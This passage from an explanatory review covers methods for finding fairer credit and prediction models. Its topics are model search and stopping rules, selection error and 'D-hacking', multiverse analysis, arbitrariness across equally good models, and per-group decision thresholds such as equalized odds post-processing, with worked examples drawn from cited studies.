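Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, set a limit on the gap and looked for the most accurate model within it. This reverses the usual search, which sets a limit on accuracy and looks for the smallest gap. Their method starts with five models with random settings. It then fits two statistical models to the results, one to predict the error that new settings would produce and one to predict the gap. The next settings to try are those that maximise

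$$\text{expected improvement in error} \times \text{probability that the gap is within the limit}.$$

After training that model, the method updates both predictions and repeats. Until a model meets the limit, it chooses settings only by how likely they are to meet the limit, regardless of accuracy.

With random forests on the Adult data and a limit of 5 points, the method found a good model five times faster than random search. In one run, ordinary tuning for accuracy never found a model within the limit. Random search found one, but it was no more accurate than predicting the same outcome for everyone.

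That last result points to a risk in any search for a small gap. The settings that affected fairness most were usually those that keep a model simple, such as the maximum depth of the trees. A very simple model gives nearly everyone the same answer, which leaves almost no gap, and this is one reason the accuracy floor matters. Less extreme settings still offered useful trade-offs. In a task predicting reoffending, Perrone and colleagues were able to cut a random forest's gap from about 13 points to 4 while its accuracy fell from 69% to 67%.

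The developers also compared their search with methods that build fairness into the training of a linear model. With a gap limit of 10 points, one such method had a lower error than the guided search on all three datasets: 16.4% against 17.5% on Adult, 18.5% against 19.6% on German Credit, and 28.5% against 30.7% on the reoffending data. The guided search beat two other fairness-trained methods. The developers measured all these errors on the same validation data they used to choose the models, so the errors are probably a little too low.

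Tuning for accuracy and fairness together doesn't always help much. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) reports that it had limited potential to improve on ordinary tuning when models were trained with added noise to protect the privacy of individual records. If few settings produce a better combination of accuracy and fairness, any tuning method is unlikely to find one.

### What another model costs

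The cost of computing depends heavily on the size of the training data. Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million models, using 137 days of processor time spread over many processors. They estimate that renting the processors would have cost about $165, or $0.00004 per model. But each of their training datasets held at most 3,000 people. Lenders often train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, with up to thousands of features, and pay correspondingly more per model.

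Retraining large neural networks many times can take much longer. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares ways to reduce bias in image models and in models that handle both images and text. Tuning every method separately on every dataset took more than 10,000 hours of A100 processor time, which is over a year of running one processor continuously.

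For a small credit model, staff time probably costs much more than computing. Someone has to set up the search, validate the chosen model and document the result for examiners. Most of that work is the same whether the search covers ten models or ten thousand, so it matters when deciding whether to search at all but hardly affects whether to train one more model. If a person has to review every candidate, though, each additional model could easily cost hundreds of dollars.

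### When to stop

A firm can always train another model, so critics of a duty to search have asked how much searching would be enough. Hays and colleagues propose that a firm stop when the expected benefit of another model no longer covers its cost. In symbols, the firm may stop after *t* models if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U_t - U_{t+1} \mid \hat U_t\,] \;\le\; \gamma = \frac{c}{b}.$$

Here *U*ₜ is the true gap of the best model so far, and *Û*ₜ is its measured gap. Training one more model costs *c*, and *b* is the value the firm places on reducing the gap by one point. If a model costs $500 and a one-point reduction is worth $50,000, the threshold γ is 0.01 point. The firm should continue as long as it expects the next model to narrow the gap by more than that.

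A lender that knew the distribution of its models' gaps could apply this rule exactly. In the normal example above, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected gain from another model falls to 0.01 point when the best gap so far is about 8.06 points, so the lender would stop at the first model with a gap at or below that level. This would take 38 models on average and cost about $19,000. The final model's gap would average about 7.7 points, a reduction worth roughly $116,000 to the firm.

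Real lenders don't know the distribution. Hays and colleagues therefore split the expected gain into two factors, the probability that the next model beats the current best and the average size of the improvement if it does. They put an upper limit on each and multiply the limits.

The limit on the probability needs no knowledge of the distribution. If a lender has trained 100 similar models, the next one has on average a 1 in 101 chance of being the best of them all. The lender may have been unlucky so far, however, in which case the chance is higher. It may also check the result after every model and stop whenever it likes, so the limit has to hold at every point in the search at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that the next model is an improvement never exceeds

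$$\bar p_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)} \quad \text{for } t \ge 2.$$

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 44% after 10 models, 7.4% after 100 and 1.0% after 1,000.

The current gap can serve as the limit on the size of an improvement, because a gap can't shrink below zero. After 100 models, with a best gap of 7.5 points, the lender could be confident that another model would reduce that gap by at most 7.5 × 0.074 = 0.55 points on average. The actual expected gain in the example is only a few thousandths of a point. The 0.55-point limit is much higher because it allows for the possibility that every improved model would have no gap at all.

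A lender that assumes more about its models can stop retraining sooner. The table applies three versions of the rule to the same example, with a cost of $500 per model and a threshold of 0.01 point. The first row is for comparison.

| What the lender knows or assumes | Models trained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The full distribution of gaps | About 38 on average | $19,000 |
| An improvement averages at most 0.8 points | About 770 | $385,000 |
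| Models become steadily rarer as the gap approaches zero | About 3,600 | $1.8 million |
| Nothing | About 7,400 | $3.7 million |

In the last row, the lender would spend $3.7 million to cut its gap by about 3.8 points, a reduction it values at $190,000. Hays and colleagues also give a more complicated probability formula that is tighter in long searches, so the larger numbers could fall somewhat. But at these prices a firm would do better to stop early and go without the certificate. The rule is much more useful when models are cheap enough to train by the thousand, although a lower cost per model also lowers the threshold, which lengthens the search.

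### How the rule performed in tests

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on the three datasets in the table of model types. They treated each full dataset as the population, drew a sample of 3,000 people from it and trained 5,000 models of each type on parts of the sample. They repeated this with 45 samples. They could measure every model on the full population, so they knew its true gap and could work out how much training another model would have gained.

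For most combinations of data and model type, accuracy varied by less than 5 points between the best and worst models, while the gap often varied by about 20 points. After about 60 models, the true gain from training another was only hundredths of a percentage point. In several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten models. The researchers used small public datasets, so these figures may not apply in industry. They expect that models trained on more data would vary less, so retraining would gain even less.

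The figure of 60 models is based on the true gains, which a firm can't see. Following the rule meant training more models than that, generally tens more, and more still for logistic regression and for every type of model on the mortgage data. Those searches covered only 100 models, so they don't show how far the rule would overshoot when the threshold is very low. A second version of the rule used the models already trained to estimate the likely size of an improvement, but it did no better because that estimate was uncertain.

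The guarantee also failed more often than it should have. The rule almost never failed when the researchers gave it each model's true gap, but a firm would have to use gaps measured on limited data. With measured gaps, the true expected gain exceeded the limit in 16% to 38% of searches on the Alabama employment data, depending on the type of model, although the target was at most 5%. The failure rate reached 48% for models trained with Fairlearn, a software package that limits the gap during training. On the mortgage data, the rule stayed within its target throughout.

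The failures involve an assumption about the difference between a model's true gap and its measured gap. The best model's true gap is usually larger, because a lucky measurement helps a model win. The guarantee requires that this difference not shrink, on average, when a new model takes the lead. Hays and colleagues blame the failures on their artificial setup, which used a fixed pool of models, and expect the assumption to hold in practice. They may be right, but their paper states the assumption with the inequality reversed, and in that form it doesn't support the proof. A firm that wanted to rely on the guarantee in court would need better evidence that it works with measured gaps.

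### What a certificate would cover

A certificate from this rule would apply only to the training recipe the developer fixed in advance. That recipe could choose at random among several types of model and many hyperparameters, and the certificate would then cover all of them. It wouldn't cover features the developer never included, other training data, or methods outside the recipe, such as training for fairness directly.

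In the New York mortgage data, a lender could retrain its logistic regression until the rule showed that further retraining was pointless, and still have a gap far larger than that of the average gradient-boosted model. Hays and colleagues recognise this and suggest that a firm use the rule to decide when to move its effort to another part of model development. A regulator could also use it to criticise a firm that had trained a million models of one kind when a hundred would have achieved nearly as much.

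The rule requires every model to be an independent draw from the same recipe, so it doesn't apply to guided searches, in which earlier results influence later models. Examples include the methods of Cruz et al. and Perrone et al., and the "semi-exhaustive" search that one lender's engineer described.

The firm also decides how much a smaller gap is worth, and therefore the threshold for stopping. An outsider can work backwards from where the firm stopped to find an upper limit on that value. In the normal example, a lender that stops at a gap of 8.5 points could have expected the next model to reduce the gap by about 0.03 points. If that model would have cost $500, the lender is acting as if a one-point reduction were worth less than about $17,000. A court or regulator could then ask whether that value is reasonable.

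In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) offer a method for people who challenge a model but can't afford to train a rival. They derive a formula for the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of models that can't be improved in either fairness or accuracy without making the other worse. The challenger trains as few as seven small models, fits the formula to them and extrapolates to a model as large as the disputed one. This requires test data, a small part of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data the developer used.

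If the disputed model is far from the estimated frontier, a fairer model of similar accuracy should exist. A developer could use the same estimate to decide whether to start a search. Cen and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, and it doesn't produce the fairer model.

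## How choosing the best of many models can mislead

A developer who trains many models sees only their measured gaps, and the smallest measured gap usually underestimates that model's true gap. Suppose 100 models all have a true selection-rate gap of 10 percentage points, and the developer measures each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest measured gap will be about 7.5 points, so the developer can report a reduction of a quarter even though the chosen model's true gap is still 10 points.

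The true gaps usually differ too, so part of the improvement is real. The next table assumes 100 models whose true gaps average 10 points with a standard deviation of 1, and shows what happens to the selected model as measurement gets noisier.

| Standard deviation of the measurement error | Winner's measured gap | Winner's true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 point | 6.5 | 8.2 |
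| 2 points | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 3 points | 2.1 | 9.2 |

When measurements are noisier, the selected model looks better but is actually worse. If the true gaps have variance *T* and the errors have variance *E*, the fraction of the apparent improvement that is real is *T*/(*T* + *E*). This fraction is a half in the second row and a tenth in the last.

### Fresh data and small groups

A fresh test set corrects the estimate because the winner's luck doesn't carry over to new applicants. In the first example, a test set of the same size would most likely show a gap between 8 and 12 points, centred on the true value of 10. But each test set gives this correction only once. If a developer dislikes the result, goes back to the search and tests the next winner on the same people, the test set becomes part of the selection and its estimates become too optimistic as well.

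The size of the error depends mainly on the smaller group. If a model approves a share *p* of each group and the test set has *n* people from that group, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}} .$$

If a model approves 70% of group A and 60% of group B, the standard error of the gap is about 1 point with 5,000 test applicants from each group. With only 500 from group B, it rises to 2.3 points, and with 100 it rises to 4.9. Adding more people from group A hardly helps. With 50,000 from group A and 500 from group B, the standard error is still 2.2 points.

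Assuming independent errors overstates the selection error in most searches, because developers usually measure all their models on the same applicants. A sample with unusually strong applicants from group B makes every model look fairer. This shared error makes all the reported gaps wrong, but it doesn't favour one model over another. Selection error comes from the applicants about whom the models disagree, so when the models are nearly alike, there is less selection error and also less to gain from choosing among them.

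### D-hacking

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, use the term "D-hacking" for choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample when the result won't hold up elsewhere. The term comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps analysing data in different ways until something looks statistically significant. A developer can D-hack by accident, by trusting the smallest gap between groups. A firm can also do it on purpose, to avoid paying for a proper search or giving up any accuracy.

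To demonstrate the problem, Black, Gillis and Hall trained four types of model to reduce the selection-rate gap between men and women. They used 2,754 Boston mortgage applications and the 1,000 cases in German Credit. They randomly split each dataset ten times, with 80% of the cases for training and 20% for testing. The table compares each model's average gap with its gap on the split where logistic regression did best.

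| Model | Boston, average | Boston, chosen split | German Credit, average | German Credit, chosen split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

Logistic regression had the largest average gap in both datasets, but a firm that reported only the chosen split could present it as the fairest of the four.

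The Boston result is more convincing than the German Credit one. A German Credit test set has 200 people, so even if half were women and the model approved 70% of everyone, the standard error of the gap would be about 6.5 points. That makes average gaps of 8.1 and 9.2 hard to tell apart. Each split also changed the training data, so the logistic regression that scored 6.7 in Boston may really have been fairer than the average one. Black, Gillis and Hall could have checked this by testing that model on other applicants.

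A second problem is that the people a model is used on may differ from those in the data. A fresh test set from the same population can't reveal this. Black, Gillis and Hall trained models on applications from Boston's urban Suffolk County and then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk County, at 1.0 point, just ahead of the support vector machine at 1.1. In the rural area, the random forest's gap grew to 5.9 and the support vector machine's to 2.7. Logistic regression's gap grew from 8.7 to 30.6. When the researchers moved income-prediction models from California to Tennessee, all four gaps grew and the fairest model again changed.

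They propose several safeguards:

- Developers should treat fairness as they already treat accuracy, by testing over several splits and reporting confidence intervals.
- They should record every analysis they ran before choosing a model, and commit in advance to how they will test it.
- Vendors that sell one model to many customers should provide a simple tool for customers to test it on their own data.
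- Regulators could run "discrimination stress tests", applying a firm's model to a hypothetical population that the firm hasn't seen.

Confidence intervals are the easiest of these to use, but an ordinary interval around the winner's validation result would still be centred on a result that was partly luck. The developer needs to compute the interval on data that wasn't used to choose the model. A secret test population is harder to game, though firms could slowly learn to fit it if they got results back often enough, so Black, Gillis and Hall suggest changing it regularly. Capping how often modellers can see fairness results would also reduce selection error, although the firm that limited runs of its bias estimator did so to protect data on race.

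United States courts have long expected plaintiffs to show that a disparity isn't due to chance. Black, Gillis and Hall argue that a firm claiming its model is fair should likewise have to show that its own figures aren't due to chance.

### Disclosing every choice

A developer can also make a model look fairer without changing it. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes firms testing a model with many fairness measures and reporting only the favourable results, or adding and removing protected attributes until the results look good. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) shows that a developer can keep the measure and the attribute fixed and still get almost any score.

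Psychology researchers developed multiverse analysis in response to findings that failed to replicate. The analyst lists every reasonable choice, runs all the combinations and reports the whole distribution of results. Simson and colleagues applied this method to models that predict whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. Nine design choices, such as the type of model, the features and the decision threshold, gave 61,440 combinations. They measured each model's departure from equalized odds as the larger of two differences between racial groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

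They then evaluated every model in 28 ways. The evaluations differed in whether they compared all racial groups separately or compared the majority with everyone else, whether they left out certain groups, and whether they used the full test data or a subset such as San Francisco residents. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model that scored 0.64 under the standard evaluation scored a perfect 0 under another.

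Very small groups probably explain much of this spread. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, so its error rates could depend on a handful of people. The score always used the largest difference between any two groups. A developer with larger groups would probably see less variation. But dropping small groups because their results are noisy also hides any real harm to them, and an outsider can't tell why the developer dropped them.

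Simson and colleagues recommend publishing all the results and warn against just picking the fairest combination. The full analysis may not be necessary, since a random 1% of the combinations gave nearly the same estimates of which choices mattered most. Evaluating one finished model in 28 ways takes even less computation because it requires no retraining. But somebody has to list the choices, and a firm that wants to mislead can leave out the ones that make its model look bad.

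### Judging a model when no held-out data remain

Selection error affects challengers as well as developers. In a lawsuit, a plaintiff might offer an alternative model after seeing both the data the lender used to build its model and the people who applied later. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas prove that if no two applicants are identical, some decision rule is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has zero disparity on another.

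The proof needs only one example, a rule that approves exactly the people in the lender's old data who repaid and every later applicant. This rule makes no mistakes on the old data and has no selection-rate gap among the later applicants. But it is useless, because it has memorised the old borrowers and does not distinguish between new ones.

A court can measure the later applicants' selection rates straight away, but it can't easily measure accuracy on them, because loans take years to repay and rejected applicants leave no repayment record. It would therefore be natural to use two datasets in this way, measuring accuracy on the old data and disparity on the new, and the absurd rule would pass both tests.

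No court would accept that rule, but a ban on memorising wouldn't solve the problem. Standard nearest-neighbour models and sufficiently flexible neural networks are also perfect on their own training data. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas conclude that measured performance can't by itself establish that a model is an LDA. They define an LDA as a model that one can *reasonably project* to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller selection-rate gap.

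Projection requires judgement. A court can usually compare the measured results of two models of the same type. But if the plaintiff offers a complicated neural network against the lender's logistic regression, the network may simply have fitted the available data more closely. The court then has to consider how complex the network is and how much data supported it.

A model can also look like an LDA only in hindsight. Suppose a lender picked at random between two models that looked equally fair during development, and data from later applicants happens to show a smaller gap for the model it didn't pick. A plaintiff could present that model as an LDA even though the lender had no way to know, and the plaintiff would then be the one D-hacking. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas would judge the lender's past conduct only on the data it had at the time. They think the later data should also count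 when deciding which model the lender should use from now on, but they leave open how a court should balance the two aims.

A court could get some held-out data by freezing the plaintiff's model and comparing selection rates on people who apply afterwards. That would give a clean estimate of the gap within months, although one of accuracy would take years.

### People whose outcome depends on the choice of model

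Even with perfect measurements, equally accurate and equally fair models can give the same applicant different decisions. Researchers often call such decisions arbitrary because nothing about the applicant explains why the lender chose one model over another.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. They train *B* models on different random samples of the training data. If *B*₁ of them predict one outcome for a person and *B*₀ the other, that person's self-consistency is

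$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)} .$$

When all 100 models agree, this is 1. A 90–10 split gives 0.82, and an even split gives 0.49, about the same as tossing a coin.

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on COMPAS, a Florida county dataset that researchers use to predict reoffending. For about half of the people, at least 18% of the models gave a different prediction from the majority (a self-consistency below 0.7). For nearly a quarter, the models were split almost evenly. A fairness measure would not have revealed this inconsistency, because it affected the racial groups almost equally and the average differences in their error rates were fairly small.

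Their remedy is an ensemble that combines the votes of many models and makes no prediction when self-consistency is too low. On the Adult data, with a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, the error rate fell from 17% with a single random forest to 8% with the ensemble, counting only the people it classified. The gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell from 6.3 to 4.1 percentage points. But the ensemble's figures leave out the people it declined to classify, among whom its error rate would have been close to 40%. On COMPAS, almost half of the people would fall below the minimum, and somebody would have to decide their cases in another way.

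Cooper and colleagues go further and argue that most standard fairness datasets show little unfairness once researchers average over many models. If so, some of the large gaps in earlier studies came from looking at a few unrepresentative models, and a search that removes such a gap may only be finding a model closer to the average. But their claim is about error rates, and groups with equal error rates can still have different selection rates, which lenders measure. Combining models into an ensemble doesn't always narrow gaps in error rates either. On New York mortgage data, one ensemble reduced false negatives for both Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants, but the gap between them rose from 0.7 to 1.1 points.

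An ensemble of all the models tends towards the average model, while a search looks for one that is much fairer than average. Using the ensemble would therefore give up much of the fairest model's advantage if that advantage is real, but the developer loses little if it is mostly luck.

### Arbitrariness without a search

A developer who trains a single model for fairness doesn't have to choose among candidates, but the result can still depend on the random seed. Long, Hsu and colleagues found in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023) that methods for making models fairer can increase this dependence. They trained random forests to predict students' performance, changing only the seed, and the forests mostly agreed. After the researchers applied a fairness method to each forest, predictions stayed consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they varied between forests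 about as much as coin flips.

On data from Brazil's college entrance exam, fairness methods cut the average difference in true and false positive rates between racial groups from 28 percentage points to 4, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But two of the three methods made the models' scores much less consistent for about half of the students, which these measures did not show. The third produced models that agreed on 90% of the students, so fairness methods don't have to make scores much less consistent.

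A fairness limit can lead to more disagreement between models, even though it rules some of them out. Long and colleagues explain this with a model that has one feature and one threshold. Without the limit, a single threshold has the lowest error. The limit excludes that threshold, and the best two that remain lie on either side of it, with equal error and fairness. For people who fall between these two, the decision depends on which one training happens to reach.

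Limits on error and unfairness can't prevent this in general. For example, 21 models could each be wrong about a different twenty-first of the population, with the mistakes spread evenly over the groups. Every model would be more than 95% accurate and equally accurate for each group, but for every person, one model would disagree with the other 20.

Averaging helps here too. Combining 30 fairness-trained models on the Brazilian data, or 17 on a dataset of United States high-school students, brought disagreement back to the level of the original forests, and the ensembles stayed fair. Long and colleagues can't guarantee that an ensemble will stay fair, because an average of fair models isn't always fair. Averaging also requires training many models, which a developer may have chosen a direct method to avoid.

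### People whom every model ranks low

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Allocation Multiplicity* that both searches and ensembles consider too few possibilities. They study cases with a fixed number of places, such as a hospital programme with room for 25 of 100 patients. Suppose 50 of the patients qualify and a model selects 25, including 21 who qualify. About 2 × 10¹⁹ other selections would also include 21 who qualify, and so be equally good by that measure. But equally accurate models may produce only a tiny and unrepresentative part of these selections, because the models learn from the same data and give low scores to many of the same people.

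Jain and colleagues tested this on data designed to resemble a real hospital's records. In simulations with 1,000 patients each, they generated hundreds of almost equally good models in four ways and used each one to select the patients with the highest predicted need. They then divided the average number of chronic illnesses among the selected Black patients by the average among the selected white patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be selected. The lowest ratio from any model was about 1.2, but an equally good selection with a ratio of about 0.9 was possible. Two of the models' selections agreed on a given patient about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for two selections drawn at random from all the equally good ones.

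The comparison is a strict one, since the researchers built the 0.9 selection from patients' actual later illnesses, which no hospital could know in advance. It shows how much better a selection could be in hindsight, and a hospital would need more information about its patients to come close to that result. But the 95% figure doesn't depend on hindsight. If several hospitals each picked a different model from the set, they would all still turn away many of the same qualified patients, and so would an ensemble of those models.

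For this reason, Jain and colleagues dispute the word "arbitrary". In their view, a model that serves the decision-maker's purpose isn't arbitrary just because another would have served it equally well. They worry more that one model, or many similar ones, will repeatedly shut out the same people. One alternative they tested is a partial lottery, which gives three quarters of the places to the highest-scoring patients and fills the rest at random from those just below. In the cases they report, the lottery lowered the share of places that went to qualified patients by at most about 2 percentage points compared with the models' own selections.

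## Adjusting the decision thresholds of one finished model

A developer can also narrow the gap without searching for another model. They train one model for accuracy alone, leave it unchanged, and choose a separate decision threshold for each group. This is the simplest form of post-processing. The developer can use the model's scores to calculate which decisions the lender can change with the least loss of accuracy.

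### A worked case

Suppose a model has estimated the probability of repayment for ten applicants, five from each group, and its estimates are right.

| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Group B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A lender that wants to make as many correct decisions as possible approves everyone who scores 0.5 or higher. It therefore approves four of the five people in group A (80%) and two of the five in group B (40%), and can expect 69.5% of its decisions to be correct. With a single threshold, the lender can close the gap in approval rates only by approving everyone or no one.

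Changing one decision costs |2*p* − 1| expected correct decisions, where *p* is the applicant's probability of repayment. Take the applicant in group B with a probability of 0.45. Denying the loan is right 55% of the time and approving it is right 45% of the time, so approval costs 0.1. These are the changes that would narrow the gap:

| Change | Cost in expected correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Approve B's 0.45 | 0.1 |
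| Approve B's 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Deny A's 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Deny A's 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Approve B's 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Deny A's 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Deny A's 0.9 | 0.8 |

Each change narrows the gap by 20 points, so the lender needs two to close it. The pair that reduces accuracy least loses 0.3 correct decisions over ten people, or 3 points of accuracy. The first change lowers accuracy by 1 point and the second by 2, so a lender willing to lose only 1 point would make only the first change and leave half the gap.

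Two different pairs cost 0.3. Both start by approving B's 0.45, and the lender can then either deny A's 0.6 or approve B's 0.4.

| | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Approved, A and B | Expected repayment among approved, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% and 40% | 75% and 70% |
| Deny A's 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 60% and 60% | 80% and 62% |
| Approve B's 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 80% and 80% | 75% and 56% |

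Both options are equally accurate, but they affect different people. The first takes a loan away from someone in group A who would probably have repaid. The second takes no loans away, but the lender makes eight loans instead of six, and both new borrowers are more likely to default than to repay. For the profit-seeking lender described earlier, which loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, the cost of changing a decision is |5*p* − 4|, and the rest of the method stays the same.

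### Why the best solution is a threshold for each group

Gordon Dai and colleagues, in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, treat choosing which decisions to change as a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to pack the most value into a bag with a weight limit. Each item is a possible change to one decision. Its weight is the expected number of correct decisions lost by making the change, |2*p* − 1|, and its value is the amount by which it narrows the gap. The weight limit is the accuracy tolerance multiplied by the number of people.

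Knapsack problems can be very hard to solve, but this one is easy because all useful changes within a group have the same value. Denying one more person in group A narrows the gap by 1 divided by the size of group A, whoever that person is. The best changes are therefore the lightest ones, which are the changes for applicants who scored closest to the original threshold. Denying the lowest-scoring approved applicants in group A is the same as raising that group's threshold, and approving the highest-scoring denied applicants in group B is the same as lowering theirs. The lender then only has to choose how many changes to make in each group, and a computer can find the best pair of numbers by sorting the applicants and stepping through the list once.

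A threshold can't separate people with identical scores. If 40 applicants in group B all score 0.45 and the lender needs to approve 20 of them, it has to choose them at random. The optimal rule in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) is therefore a threshold for each group, with some randomisation near that threshold.

For true positive or false positive rates, the value of a change also depends on the applicant. Approving someone with a repayment probability of 0.45 raises a group's expected true positive rate more than approving someone with a probability of 0.2. Dai and colleagues solve this version approximately by first making the changes with the most value per unit of weight. The remaining gap exceeds the smallest possible gap by at most about one person's contribution.

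### How much accuracy it takes

Dai and colleagues applied the method for selection rates to three public datasets. They estimated each person's probability with a logistic regression trained on other people in the same dataset. Using XGBoost instead made no notable difference.

| Dataset | People | Groups compared | Accuracy needed to remove the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Women and men | 0.4 points |
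| Heritage Health | 184,308 | People over 60 and others | Less than 0.5 points |
| Adult | 46,443 | Women and men | Slightly more than 2 points |

A comparison method draws classifiers at random from all those within the accuracy tolerance. This imitates a developer who selects for accuracy and checks fairness only afterwards. On German Credit, with a tolerance of 2 points, the fairest of 40 random classifiers would cut the gap by about 46%. The direct method removed the whole gap using a fifth of that tolerance. On the Health data, random drawing barely helped, although it worked better when limited to logistic regressions.

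The random classifiers were a poor substitute for a real search because they were drawn from every possible way of assigning decisions to the people in the data, including many that no training algorithm would produce. The logistic regressions are closer to what a lender would train, but they also did much worse than the direct method.

One weakness is that Dai and colleagues calculated accuracy and the gap from the estimated probabilities instead of from whether people actually repaid. If the model overstates how often women near the threshold repay, approving them will reduce accuracy more than calculated. The figures in the table therefore show how much accuracy the method would lose if the estimated probabilities were right.

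### Equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) popularised setting thresholds by group to meet a fairness criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They proposed equalized odds, which equalises true and false positive rates across groups, and equal opportunity, which equalises only the true positive rates. They rejected equal selection rates because a lender could achieve them by choosing good applicants from group A and choosing carelessly from group B. Equal selection rates also rule out even a perfect model if the groups repay at different rates.

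The method uses an ROC curve for each group, which plots the group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. Equal opportunity requires only two ordinary thresholds, one for each group. To find them, the lender picks a true positive rate, reads off the threshold that produces it in each group, and adds up the cost of the mistakes. It then repeats this for other rates and chooses the one with the lowest total cost.

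Equalized odds is harder because both rates have to match, and the two curves may never cross except where the lender approves everyone or no one. Suppose the model predicts better for group A. These numbers are invented:

| | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Group B, best threshold | 80% | 20% |
| Group A, best threshold | 85% | 15% |
| Group A, strict threshold | 70% | 5% |
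| Group A, lenient threshold | 90% | 35% |

No single threshold gives group A the same rates as group B. But the lender can match group B's rates by approving everyone in group A above the strict threshold, denying everyone below the lenient one, and tossing a coin for those in between. This averages the last two rows, giving rates of 80% and 20%.

The lender has met equalized odds by making worse decisions about group A, and nobody in group B is better off. Hardt and colleagues accept that the group with the worst predictions limits how accurate the decisions can be for every group. They see an advantage in this, because the lender loses money until it collects better data on that group. But the method also harms the repayers in group A who are refused loans because they lose a coin toss.

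Allowing a small difference between the groups' rates avoids most of this damage. In the example, the groups' best thresholds produce a 5-point difference in each rate, so a lender that accepts that difference can keep both thresholds without making any decisions at random. Exact equality is often impossible on a finite sample. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) points out that if one group has two repayers and the other has three, their true positive rates can match only at 0 or 100%.

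### How close this comes to the best possible classifier

Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the true probability of repayment given an applicant's features and group, no classifier that meets equalized odds has a lower expected loss than the best one that uses only the score and the group. Two applicants from the same group with the same score may have very different features, but those differences don't help predict who will repay, so a more complicated rule that uses them can't reduce the expected loss further.

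Real scores are only estimates, so the researchers also limit the damage from a poor one. Let *R* be the lender's score and *R*\* the true probability. The best equalized-odds classifier built from *R* satisfies

$$\text{loss from } R \;\le\; \text{lowest possible loss} + 2\sqrt{2}\, d(R,R^*).$$

The share of repayers in group A who score above a given threshold may differ between *R* and *R*\*. The distance *d* is the largest such difference across all thresholds and all four combinations of group and outcome.

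The theorem holds for equal opportunity too. It requires a bounded loss, such as the error rate. The lender must also be able to use group membership and, where necessary, randomise its decisions. The lowest possible loss depends on which features the lender has. If the lender never recorded rent payments, the theorem doesn't show how its classifier compares with one that uses them.

The result gives only a weak guarantee. With a distance of 0.02, the classifier's error rate could be up to 5.7 points higher than the best one's, and lenders often reject a loss of 1 or 2 points. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point would require a distance below 0.004. A lender also can't measure the distance, because it doesn't know the true probabilities. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether ordinary models are good enough.

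### One adjusted model against a thousand others

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) reports the largest experiment of this kind. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models in 11 settings, using six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million people. The five main datasets came from a United States census survey and covered income, employment, commuting time, health insurance and moving house. The protected attribute was race, and the fairness criterion was equalized odds.

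In each setting they trained 1,000 models, 50 from each of 20 methods. Four were ordinary methods, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. The other 16 combined these with techniques that change the data or the training to make a model fairer. They chose each model's hyperparameters at random.

Earlier comparisons had often put post-processing at a disadvantage. They held it to exact equality while allowing its rivals some slack, and they started from different models, so a method could appear fairer when it merely had better scores. Cruz and Hardt dealt with the first problem by calculating the best thresholds for any permitted level of inequality. For the second, they invented "unprocessing". This takes a model trained for fairness, keeps its scores, and sets the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy with no fairness limit. It shows how good the underlying scores are.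 The experiment then went as follows:

1. Unprocess all 1,000 models and find the one with the highest accuracy on validation data.
2. Set group thresholds for that model alone, once for each permitted level of inequality.
3. Compare the results on test data with the 1,000 original models.

In every setting, the one adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of inequality, within the margin of error. Adjusting thresholds was also quick, while one of the fairness-training methods took about ten times as long as ordinary gradient boosting.

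Cruz and Hardt imitated model search by training 1,000 models with different hyperparameters. They could match any combination of accuracy and fairness found among these models by adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate one.

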